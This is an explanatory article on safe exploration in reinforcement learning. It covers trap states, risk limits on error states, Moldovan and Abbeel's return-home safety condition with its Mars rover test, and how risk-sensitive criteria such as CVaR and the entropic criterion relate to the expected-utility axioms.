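# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: risk-sensitive criteria and detecting dangerous actions

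## Why exploration can do lasting harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and observing the results. Nobody shows it the correct actions. It receives a numerical score after each step and uses these scores to work out which behaviour earns the most. To do so it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action partly to learn what it does. In a simulator, a bad action only lowers the score, but a physical machine can break before the agent has a chance to use what it learned. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn from unfamiliar actions without doing irreversible harm.

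### The basic terms

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook gives the example of a battery-powered robot that searches an office for empty cans.

A *state* is the agent's situation when it chooses an action. For this robot, the state is whether the battery is high or low. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when its battery is low, go back to base and recharge. A *reward* is the number that follows an action, here +1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies during a search. The *transition model* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, searching on a low battery might leave the battery low with probability 0.8 and drain it completely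 with probability 0.2. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "search when high, recharge when low". It may also assign probabilities to several actions.

The states, actions, transition model and rewards make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. So if old batteries fade faster than new ones, the state must include the battery's age.

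The *return* is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can that the robot picks up on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. Picking up one can on every step forever gives a return of 10. Because transitions involve chance, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The usual aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over those runs.

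The worst mistake this robot can make is to let its battery die. Somebody then fetches and recharges it, and it starts its next step with a full battery. The penalty is −3, which equals the reward for collecting three cans.

### What exploration guarantees assume

The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the available actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent picks the action that looks worse in 5% of decisions, so the probability that it tries that action at least once in 100 decisions is 99.4%. The random draw is as likely to select a ruinous action as a harmless one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still teaches the rule as part of training deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the return of each action. *A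 Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) points out that most exploration methods likewise don't account for risk.

Another approach assumes that unfamiliar actions are highly rewarding, instead of relying on chance to explore them. In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent plans with a model in which any action it has not yet tried often enough earns the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving that reward. The agent follows the best policy for this model, which tends to draw it towards whatever is unfamiliar. Once the agent has tried an action a set number of times, the algorithm marks the action as known and replaces these assumptions with the frequencies the agent observed. This works like an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying what the agent does not know well. *Safe Exploration in Markov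 Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observes that most existing exploration algorithms rely on some kind of bonus.

Both rules come with guarantees, and the guarantees depend on the agent being able to come back from wherever it goes. Moldovan and Abbeel call a Markov decision process ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some suitable policy. In such an environment every mistake is repairable, given time. Epsilon-greedy then works in the long run for a simple reason: as *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, a policy that gives every action some probability will, in an ergodic process, visit every state in the limit. The agent never runs out of chances to correct its estimates. (A stricter textbook definition, which Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, reproduce, requires every fixed deterministic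 policy to settle into one and the same kind of recurring pattern, a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Exploration needs only the weaker version.)

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, their R-max agent comes close to the best achievable average reward within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They did not formally require ergodicity, but they scored each policy by its average reward from the worst possible starting state. If the environment contains a pit with no way out, the worst starting state is the bottom of the pit, so the theorem still holds but guarantees almost nothing. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledged that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is right until it has tried the alternatives, so it can learn to behave well only in states it can revisit. They considered their results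 interesting mainly for environments where every state can be reached from every other.

The formula in R-max also requires many revisits. With ten states, rewards of at most 1, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a best policy that takes ten steps to approach its average reward, the agent must try each action about 64 billion times before treating it as known. This is a worst-case figure used for the proof, but an agent cannot try an action even twice if the first try destroys it.

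### Trap states

A trap state is a state from which the agent cannot get back to where it could do well. Moldovan and Abbeel's main example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. They also give an example without damage, in which a skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. A trap differs from the end of a game episode, after which the program returns the agent to the start.

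Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a two-state example in which a single trap makes it impossible to guarantee successful learning. The agent starts in a state where action *a* gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action *b* moves it to a second state where it earns 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* swap roles, and before its first move the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy would have earned. Learning succeeds if regret over *T* steps grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. If the agent opens with *b* with probability *p*, its expected regret is at least about *pT* in the first environment and (1 − *p*)*T* in the second, so in one of them it is at least about *T*/2 whatever *p* is. No algorithm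 can therefore succeed in both. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses an example of the same form to show that the general reinforcement-learning problem is not learnable unless the agent can recover from its mistakes.

Exploring more cleverly does not solve the problem, because the agent lacks information about what untried actions do. An untried action might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot ignore it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and finds that nearly all of learning theory avoids it by assuming, openly or not, that the agent can recover from any error. Some proofs periodically reset the agent to its starting point, while others assume that every state can be reached from every other.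 The least visible version of the assumption is to compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. An agent that has fallen into Hell then scores perfectly, because no policy could earn more from there.

Where the assumption fails, the thoroughness that made the exploration rules work becomes harmful. Kosoy notes that learners with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter if their designers built them to do well across a broad enough class of environments. In the epsilon-greedy example above, if the worse-looking action leads into a pit, the probability that the agent is in the pit by the hundredth decision is 99.4%.

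*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general version. It considers agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep testing everything. If the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment beforehand. It does not cover an agent that starts with some knowledge of what is dangerous, or that can get it from somebody who has it. Kosoy likewise concludes that the problem has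 no solution without prior knowledge.

An agent can make fatal mistakes harmlessly in simulation, but this helps only as far as the simulation is faithful. Kosoy is concerned with tasks such as surgery or flying a spacecraft when the simulator misses important intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not contain. Practice in a simulator leaves fewer unfamiliar actions to try in the world, but some of those may still be traps.

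### Two kinds of uncertainty

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point for each time step on the way. The direct route needs only 10 steps, but it leads through a crowd, and the robot has a 1% risk of destruction there every time it goes that way. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected score for a single trip, at about 89 points against 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. When those lost trips are counted, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

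The 1% in this story comes from chance. Even a robot that knows its environment perfectly may not know whether today's trip will be its last, and observing the same crowd a thousand more times would not lower the figure. García and Fernández call this inherent uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues also consider a variant in which the robot might be in a small town or a big city, where the danger differs. If the robot does not know which, it faces what García and Fernández call parameter uncertainty, which shrinks with evidence. A policy that does well on average across the town and the city may not be the best policy for either.

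Moldovan and Abbeel represent ignorance by a *belief*, a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in, and they show why ignorance needs separate treatment. In one of their examples, the agent considers two environments equally likely. Both contain a way home from a certain state, but it lies in a different direction in each. Entering that state is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists, because the agent does not know which direction to take.

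Later sections use the following example of ignorance. A robot is at a fork between a path it knows well and a shortcut it has never taken. Two models of the shortcut fit everything the robot has observed so far. The shortcut is safe under model A, but under model B it ends in a pit, where the robot receives no further reward.

| Choice | Return under model A (belief 0.9) | Return under model B (belief 0.1) |
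|---|---|---|
| Known path | 10 | 10 |
| Untried shortcut | 20 | −50, and the robot is in the pit for good |

The shortcut always works under model A and never works under model B, and the 0.1 is the probability that B is correct. The robot therefore has a 90% chance of surviving ten crossings, and a single success shows that A is correct. If the 0.1 were instead an independent risk of slipping on each crossing, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The first crossing is equally dangerous in both cases. Whether it is worth making depends on the *criterion*, the rule that turns a distribution of possible returns into one number to maximise.

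### Two places to intervene

García and Fernández sorted safe reinforcement learning methods by what they change. Methods in the first group change the criterion the agent maximises from the plain average return to, for example, the worst return it could get, the average minus a penalty for spread, or the average subject to a limit on some other quantity. At the fork, such a method would weight the −50 differently than an average does.

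Methods in the second group keep the criterion unchanged and change how the agent explores. Most of them use outside knowledge, such as a good starting policy, recorded demonstrations, or a teacher whom the robot can ask about the shortcut before taking it. For example, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition used an evolutionary method, which creates new policies from a population of old ones. Its designers seeded the first population with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. Other methods in the group use a measure of risk to decide how often the agent tries each action.

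The two groups overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge. An agent with a new criterion also explores differently, so in a sense the second group contains the first. Screening draws on both. Before taking an action, the agent predicts its outcomes and flags the action if they are too bad. This intervenes in exploration, but someone must first decide what counts as "too bad".

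## Stating which outcomes count as dangerous

### Error states

The most direct way to define danger is to list the states that the agent must stay out of. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) calls these error states. The risk of a policy is the probability that an agent following it ever enters an error state. The designer chooses a limit ω, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk is at most ω. In a chemical plant that can explode when the temperature or pressure gets too high, the return would be the plant's yield and the risk would be the probability of an explosion.

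Geibel and Wysotzki object to subtracting a large penalty from the return whenever the plant explodes, because a designer can't tell from the size of the penalty how likely an explosion remains. They also think it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when human lives are at stake. Their own algorithm also weighs risk against return, but it sets the weight automatically. It starts from the policy with the lowest risk and increases the weight on the return until the risk from some starting state exceeds ω.

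They tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two edges, where 21% of moves go in a wrong direction, and set the risk limit ω to 0.13. The policy with the highest return had an average value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two starting states. The policy with the lowest risk stayed within the limit everywhere, with a value of 0.442. The algorithm's final policy was between these two, with a weight of 0.64 on the return. Reaching a goal earns 1, and when return and risk share a discount factor, this weight is equivalent to a penalty of about 1.6 per error, which a designer would have had no obvious reason to choose.

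Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. Ordinary training with a penalty did about as well as their constrained method if they chose the penalty's weight well. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. When they raised the penalties in a drone task, training became unstable.

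A limit on the risk of entering error states protects only against dangers that somebody has listed. If nobody lists mud as an error state, a robot that gets stuck in it has taken no risk by this measure. García and Fernández point out that an agent learning the risk by trial and error must enter error states repeatedly before it can estimate how likely they are. An agent in the real world therefore needs another source for the estimate, such as a model or recorded data.

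### Grading states by what can still go wrong

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explore on industrial plants without damaging them. They start from a single damaging step and work backwards:

- A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below a safety threshold τ.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition will never happen.
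- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are *safe*.

An action has the same grade as its worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. The agent may pass through critical states, because it can still escape them by acting correctly, but it must never enter a supercritical state.

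Hans and colleagues' test problem, a simplified gas turbine, shows why the middle grades matter. Burning more fuel produces more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above one half. The reward rises with power and falls with humming, and τ is −1. Suppose fuel is at 0.95 and humming at 4. By their formulas, the reward on reaching this state is about 3.0, while the best policy averages 1.166. A check on the current reward would therefore miss the danger until it was too late, because the state is already supercritical. Even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 7.2 and then 12.2, and the reward drops to 1.3 and then to −2.9, which is below τ.

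The grading is very strict because any positive probability counts. Moldovan and Abbeel note that in most environments there is always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. A helicopter in gusty wind would be in a supercritical state wherever it flew, and so could not explore. The grading is lenient in another respect, because it covers only the damage done in a single step. With τ at −1, a machine could lose 0.9 on every step for a year without a fatal transition.

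### Limits on averages and on probabilities

A designer who accepts some danger has to say how much. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the ordinary kind and sets a limit on each. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven types of limit. One of the most popular restricts the expected total cost:

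maximise E[R] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost of step t, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and d is the limit. This form is popular because the total cost has the same structure as the return, so algorithms built for one can handle the other.

A limit on an average permits disasters as long as they are rare enough. If an agent is allowed to crash 0.01 times per episode on average, it can crash 100 times over 10,000 episodes. A mixture of policies can also meet such a limit even if one of them is very dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses mixed policies, in which the agent draws one policy at random before each episode and follows it throughout. One of the paper's constraints keeps the probability of hitting a rock below a threshold, and only the mixture has to satisfy it. An agent would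 satisfy a limit of 0.01 if it followed a policy that never hits the rock in 99% of episodes and one that always hits it in the other 1%.

A limit on average harm also lets the agent trade small harms against large ones. Suppose a scuff counts as 0.01, a crash counts as 1, and the average total per episode may not exceed 0.1. The agent may then scuff itself ten times in every episode or crash in one episode out of ten. A designer who cares mainly about crashes can set a separate limit on them.

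The alternative is to limit the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. If a crash ends the episode, this is the same as limiting the average number of crashes per episode, and a limit of 0.01 still allows 100 crashes in 10,000 episodes. The two limits differ when a violation can happen many times in an episode. For example, a robot that overheats for 50 steps in one episode out of 100 spends an average of 0.5 steps per episode overheated, but the probability that it overheats at all during an episode is only 0.01.

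The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this fact, known as Boole's inequality, to relate the two kinds of limit. An agent that keeps the expected number below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01, but the reverse does not hold. The limit on the expected number is therefore stricter, and the overheating robot would fail it. Researchers often use it anyway, because problems with a limit on probability are hard to solve directly. Mestres and colleagues used it in their experiments after finding that limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse.

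An even stricter criterion requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1. The agent can track how much of the limit remains and take an action only if its cost fits within that amount. Wachi and colleagues note that such policies are usually safer but earn less reward.

When the limit applies also matters for exploration. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for limits on total cost usually aim to satisfy them once learning has converged, and only encourage safety before then, so an agent can meet that goal even if it crashes 500 times while learning a safe policy. Algorithms that constrain every step are typically designed to ensure safety during training too. One exception among total-cost methods comes from Mestres and colleagues, who prove that, with high probability, their method keeps violations of the limit small throughout training. They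 acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of the proof's assumptions, including the one about the number of trial runs per update.

### Requiring a way home

All of these limits require someone to identify the harmful states or put a cost on them. Sometimes this is easy. In a 2011 workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel note that experienced pilots can specify safe ranges of position, speed and tilt for a robot helicopter. For a chemical plant that must keep running during experiments, they suggest a minimum expected revenue. But nobody can list all the places where a robot crawling through earthquake rubble might get stuck. For such cases, they propose that the robot should always be able to return to its starting point.

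Their 2012 paper turns this into a formula. The agent leaves its home state and explores with an outbound policy πₒ, until at some moment the experimenter recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy πᵣ. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if

there is one πᵣ such that E_M E_S [ P(home | S, πᵣ, M) ] ≥ δ

M is a model of the environment drawn from the agent's belief, and S is the agent's state when it is recalled after following πₒ in that model. P is the probability that πᵣ then eventually returns the agent home. The formula averages this probability over both chance and the agent's ignorance of the environment. The recall time can be fixed or random. Moldovan and Abbeel mostly assume that a recall comes after each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 the agent explores for about 100 steps on average.

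Suppose the recall comes after the robot at the fork has crossed the shortcut. The robot can then get home under model A, to which it assigns probability 0.9, but not under model B. Crossing is therefore δ-safe for any δ up to 0.9.

The condition is hard to check for larger problems. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it for every belief in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their proof turns a logical formula into a map. The agent can leave a location only if a certain true-or-false variable is true, and it does not know the variables' values. It has some chance of getting home exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.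 The problem is hard because the agent does not know the transition probabilities. If they were known, linear programming would solve it efficiently.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three definitions that look more natural, and found a counterexample to each.

Safety depends on how often the agent takes a risk, so it belongs to policies rather than to individual states or actions. A counterexample shows the problem with labeling states and actions as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones. Two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One then moves back and forth harmlessly and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action with a 10% chance of dropping the agent into a state with no exit, so the agent eventually ends up there with certainty. If the designer forbids the shared state, the agent loses the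 safe policy, and if the designer allows it, the agent may follow the unsafe one. Hans and colleagues can label states because they tolerate no risk, but labels stop working once a designer accepts a small risk per visit, because that risk accumulates.

The formula uses *one* return policy across all the models that the agent considers possible, because requiring only that a way back exists in each model does not ensure safety. The earlier pair of environments meets that weaker requirement but is still unsafe. The way home is in a different direction in each environment, so any single return policy picks a direction and is right with probability 0.5.

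The last idea is to average the models into one and check safety there. However, averaging treats uncertainty about which model is correct as randomness in the environment. For example, a gate on the way home might always open under one model and never open under another, with equal belief in each. In the averaged model the gate opens half the time, so a robot that tries ten times gets through with probability 99.9%. In reality every try has the same result, so the probability stays at 50%. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, a policy is similarly safe in the averaged model but unsafe under the belief.

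### Correcting the averaged model

The averaged model is still attractive, because planning in a single model is so much easier than planning in all of them at once. Moldovan and Abbeel keep it and subtract a correction wherever the models disagree. For each state s and action a, the correction is

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the transition probability in a model drawn from the belief, and P̄ is its average over all models. σ is zero if P is the same in every model, and becomes more negative the more P varies between them. The averaged model with this correction provably never overstates the true probability of getting home.

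One of their grid worlds shows the size of the effect. Each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. If it moves east, it can return only through a square it hasn't seen yet, and one of the five possible heights would block the way. The true probability of return is therefore 0.8. In the averaged model, an attempt to pass succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, so it can try again. The probability v of return then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 1.

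The correction, σ, adds a term for each of the two possible next states, the square ahead and the current square. The square ahead has an average probability of 0.8, but with probability 0.2 the true figure is 0, which contributes −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. The current square contributes the same amount, −0.2 × 0.8, so σ is −0.32. The equation becomes v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, and v is 0.6. This matches Moldovan and Abbeel's observation that their agent moved east at δ ≤ 0.6 but not at δ = 1. The method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two, at 0.4 instead of 0.2. They found that half the correction would have been enough in these grid worlds, and with σ at −0.16 the equation gives exactly 0.8.

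With this correction, the agent can plan in two stages. It first finds the best return policy and the corrected probability of getting home from each state. Then it looks for the outbound policy that explores the most while keeping the average of these probabilities at or above δ, after a further correction for the outbound trip. The first stage is an ordinary Markov decision process and the second is a constrained one, and standard methods solve both efficiently. However, the corrections sometimes make the agent reject policies that are δ-safe.

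### Exploring Mars in simulation

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data from orbit. They divided the area into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, meaning how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's heights.

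| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Averaged model without correction, 0.98 | About as poor as no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious constrained rover learned more than twice as much, and the one at δ = 0.70 learned eleven times as much. In this environment, then, caution conflicted with exploration only when the limit was quite strict. The uncorrected constraint failed even at a nominal level of 0.98, so the third counterexample matters in practice. Planning with the correction took three to seven times as long as planning without any constraint, but it still took only a few seconds per step, which seems acceptable for a rover whose instructions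 from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive.

The experiment is better evidence about exploration than about safety, because Moldovan and Abbeel report how much each rover learned but not how often a rover at δ = 0.70 gets stuck over many runs. They also treated the heights of neighbouring squares as independent, which they are not in real terrain.

Being able to get home is also a narrow idea of safety. A household robot could knock somebody over, roll back to its charger and still satisfy the condition. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let designers combine several constraints, each with its own δ. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) combine the requirements in a single definition. A state is completely safe only if it is harmless in itself, the agent can reach it from the current safe region without leaving safe states, and there is a guaranteed way back that passes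 only through harmless states. They designed this for robots that skid or push objects around, because earlier methods for gradually expanding a safe region had typically neglected such randomness. However, they assume that the agent knows the probabilities of its own movements, which Moldovan and Abbeel's rover did not know.

### Choosing the threshold and the horizon

A threshold is hard to interpret without a horizon, the period over which it applies. By Boole's inequality, to keep the probability of any crash in 10,000 episodes at or below 0.01, it is enough to keep the probability of a crash in each episode at or below 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. Mestres and colleagues make the same division within an episode. Their humanoid takes 50 decisions per second for 10 seconds, so a limit of 1% per episode becomes a limit of 0.00002 for each of the 500 decisions.

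Discounting loosens such a limit. With γ = 0.99, a violation on the last of 500 steps counts less than a hundredth as much as one on the first. The allowance that guaranteed a 1% limit without discounting then guarantees only that the probability of a violation is below about 30%, under Mestres and colleagues' formula. They still used discounting because it worked better in practice, and they give a smaller allowance that restores the original limit. Geibel and Wysotzki instead suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the undiscounted risk to decide whether a policy is acceptable.

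The horizon also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In the gas turbine example, the doomed state with humming at 4 passes a one-step forecast but fails a two-step forecast. In the Mars example, γ was 0.999, so each plan looked ahead about 1,000 steps on average, although the run lasted 15,000. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm makes a new plan at every step and treats the agent's current position as home, so the guarantee covers each plan separately, not the whole run. If a robot takes ten unrelated shortcuts because each is safe at level 0.9, the risks compound as they did for ten independent crossings at the fork.

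The environment limits how strict the threshold can be. On Mars, exploration at δ = 1 was impossible. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm starts with the lowest-risk policy it can find, so this limit shows up at the start. If even that policy's risk exceeds ω, the designer must accept more danger, give the agent more information or abandon the task. In this situation, Moldovan and Abbeel's 2011 version defaults to maximising the agent's safety instead of trying to explore.

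Within the feasible range, the choice of δ depends on how bad the outcome would be, which none of these definitions can determine. At δ = 0.95, the robot at the fork must not take the shortcut, however much reward it could collect on the other side. At δ = 0.9, the constraint lets it cross, and whether it does depends on the criterion it maximises.

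## Choosing between expected utility and a risk-sensitive criterion

At the fork, the known path always returns 10, while the shortcut returns 20 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. A robot that maximises its expected return takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's expected return is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. A designer who wants the robot to avoid the shortcut can average something other than the raw return, or replace the average with a different rule. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether replacing the average is rational.

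### The criteria and their formulas

Let R be the random return of an option. The *expected return*, E[R], is its probability-weighted average.

*Expected utility*, E[u(R)], converts each return into a utility with a function u and takes the average. If u is concave, each further point of return adds less utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain return to any gamble with the same average. The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, so the designer can set u(−50) = 0 and u(20) = 1. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.9, and the robot refuses if u(10) is above 0.9. A linear u gives u(10) = 60/70, or about 0.86, so a slight curve is enough to reverse the choice.

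The *entropic criterion* is

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)]

The exponential makes low returns count for much more than high ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into points of return. With β = 0.01 the shortcut is worth 10.3, so the robot still crosses. With β = 0.02 it is worth 6.7, so the robot takes the other route. The two routes are equally good when β is about 0.011.

The sign convention for β varies between papers. García and Fernández define a positive β as risk-averse but write the criterion as (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)], for which a negative β is risk-averse. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) also uses negative values for risk aversion. The formula above has the same form as the one in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), and a larger positive β means more risk aversion. Reversing the sign of β converts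 between the two forms.

*Mean minus variance* subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[R] − λ Var(R)

The shortcut's variance is 441, so its value is 13 − 441λ, which falls below 10 when λ exceeds about 0.0068. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that for small β the entropic criterion is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.01 this approximation gives the shortcut a value of 10.8, while the exact value is 10.3. The approximation is too high because variance does not depend on whether a rare large outcome is a loss or a gain.

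*CVaR at level α*, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. An equivalent formula is

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(0, η − R)] }

where η is a trial threshold and the second term penalises returns below it. If α is 0.1 or less, the worst fraction contains only the pit, so the shortcut is worth −50. For larger α it is worth 20 − 7/α, which is 6 at α = 0.5 and reaches 10 at α = 0.7.

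The *worst-case criterion* uses only the lowest possible return, which is −50 for the shortcut. The entropic criterion approaches this value as β grows, and CVaR approaches it as α shrinks.

| Criterion | Value of the shortcut (known path: 10) | When the robot refuses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 13 | Never |
| Expected utility | 0.9, on a scale where u(−50) = 0 and u(20) = 1 | u(10) above 0.9 |
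| Entropic | 6.7 at β = 0.02 | β above about 0.011 |
| Mean minus variance | 8.6 at λ = 0.01 | λ above about 0.0068 |
| CVaR | 6 at α = 0.5 | α below 0.7 |
| Worst case | −50 | Always |

García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger that shows how much these criteria can differ. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ, while for policy μ both are 310 + 2γ. Maximising the expected return selects π, which gains one point on average but can return 266 less than μ. The worst-case criterion selects μ, which seems sensible here, but it would still select μ if π's expected return were 10,000.

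### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The usual argument for expected utility starts from conditions on preferences. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives their axioms in roughly this form:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
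- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent mixes A and B with the same third lottery in the same proportions, its preference between them stays the same.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine this function except for the choice of zero and unit. The axioms do not require the function to be linear, so they allow any degree of aversion to variability in returns.

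### Which criteria satisfy the axioms

The entropic criterion satisfies them. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that it is the certainty equivalent for the utility function u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β, meaning the certain return whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. It therefore ranks options as expected utility does with this u. Economists measure risk aversion by −u″/u′, the curvature of u relative to its slope, and for this function the measure equals β at every return. A robot that refuses the shortcut will therefore still refuse it if somebody adds 1,000 points to every outcome, so that the choice is between a certain 1,010 and a gamble on 1,020 or 950. A designer who would accept the gamble in the second case but not the first needs a different utility function.

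The worst-case criterion violates continuity. The known path's return of 10 lies between the gamble's possible returns of 20 and −50, so continuity requires that some probability of the pit make the gamble exactly as good as the path. For an agent that maximises expected return, this probability is 1/7. Under the worst-case criterion, no such probability exists, because the gamble is worth 20 if the probability of the pit is zero and −50 otherwise.

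Worse, mean minus variance can favour a controller that never does better than the alternative and sometimes does worse. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first therefore has a lower cost in one case and the same cost in the others. But adding the variance to the average cost gives 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second. The first controller is penalised for its cost of 1 because that outcome increases the spread. No agent that maximises expected utility would make this choice if its utility always falls as cost rises.

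CVaR violates independence. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that an operator will call the robot away to a job worth 20, whichever route it has selected. The choice of route then matters only with probability 0.6. The robot uses CVaR at α = 0.5:

| Situation | Known path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The choice certainly matters | 10 | 6 |
| The choice matters with probability 0.6, and otherwise the return is 20 | 10 | 11.6 |

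The preference reverses in the second situation because the pit has a probability of only 0.06, so the worst half of the shortcut's outcomes averages (0.06 × −50 + 0.44 × 20)/0.5 = 11.6. The known path still gives 10 throughout its worst half, so the chance of getting 20 from the operator doesn't raise that average. Under expected utility, the operator's job adds 0.4 × u(20) to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. Under the entropic criterion with β = 0.02, for example, the robot prefers the known path in both situations, by 10 to 6.7 in the first and 13.8 to 11.6 in the second.

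The reversal occurs because the threshold η in the CVaR formula depends on the option. If η were fixed, CVaR would be the expected value of a piecewise-linear utility u. But at α = 0.5, η is 20 for the shortcut and 10 for the known path, so no single utility function covers both. Mean minus variance can produce the same kind of reversal, but here only for a narrow range of λ. At λ = 0.007, the robot refuses the shortcut when the choice certainly matters but accepts it when the operator may call.

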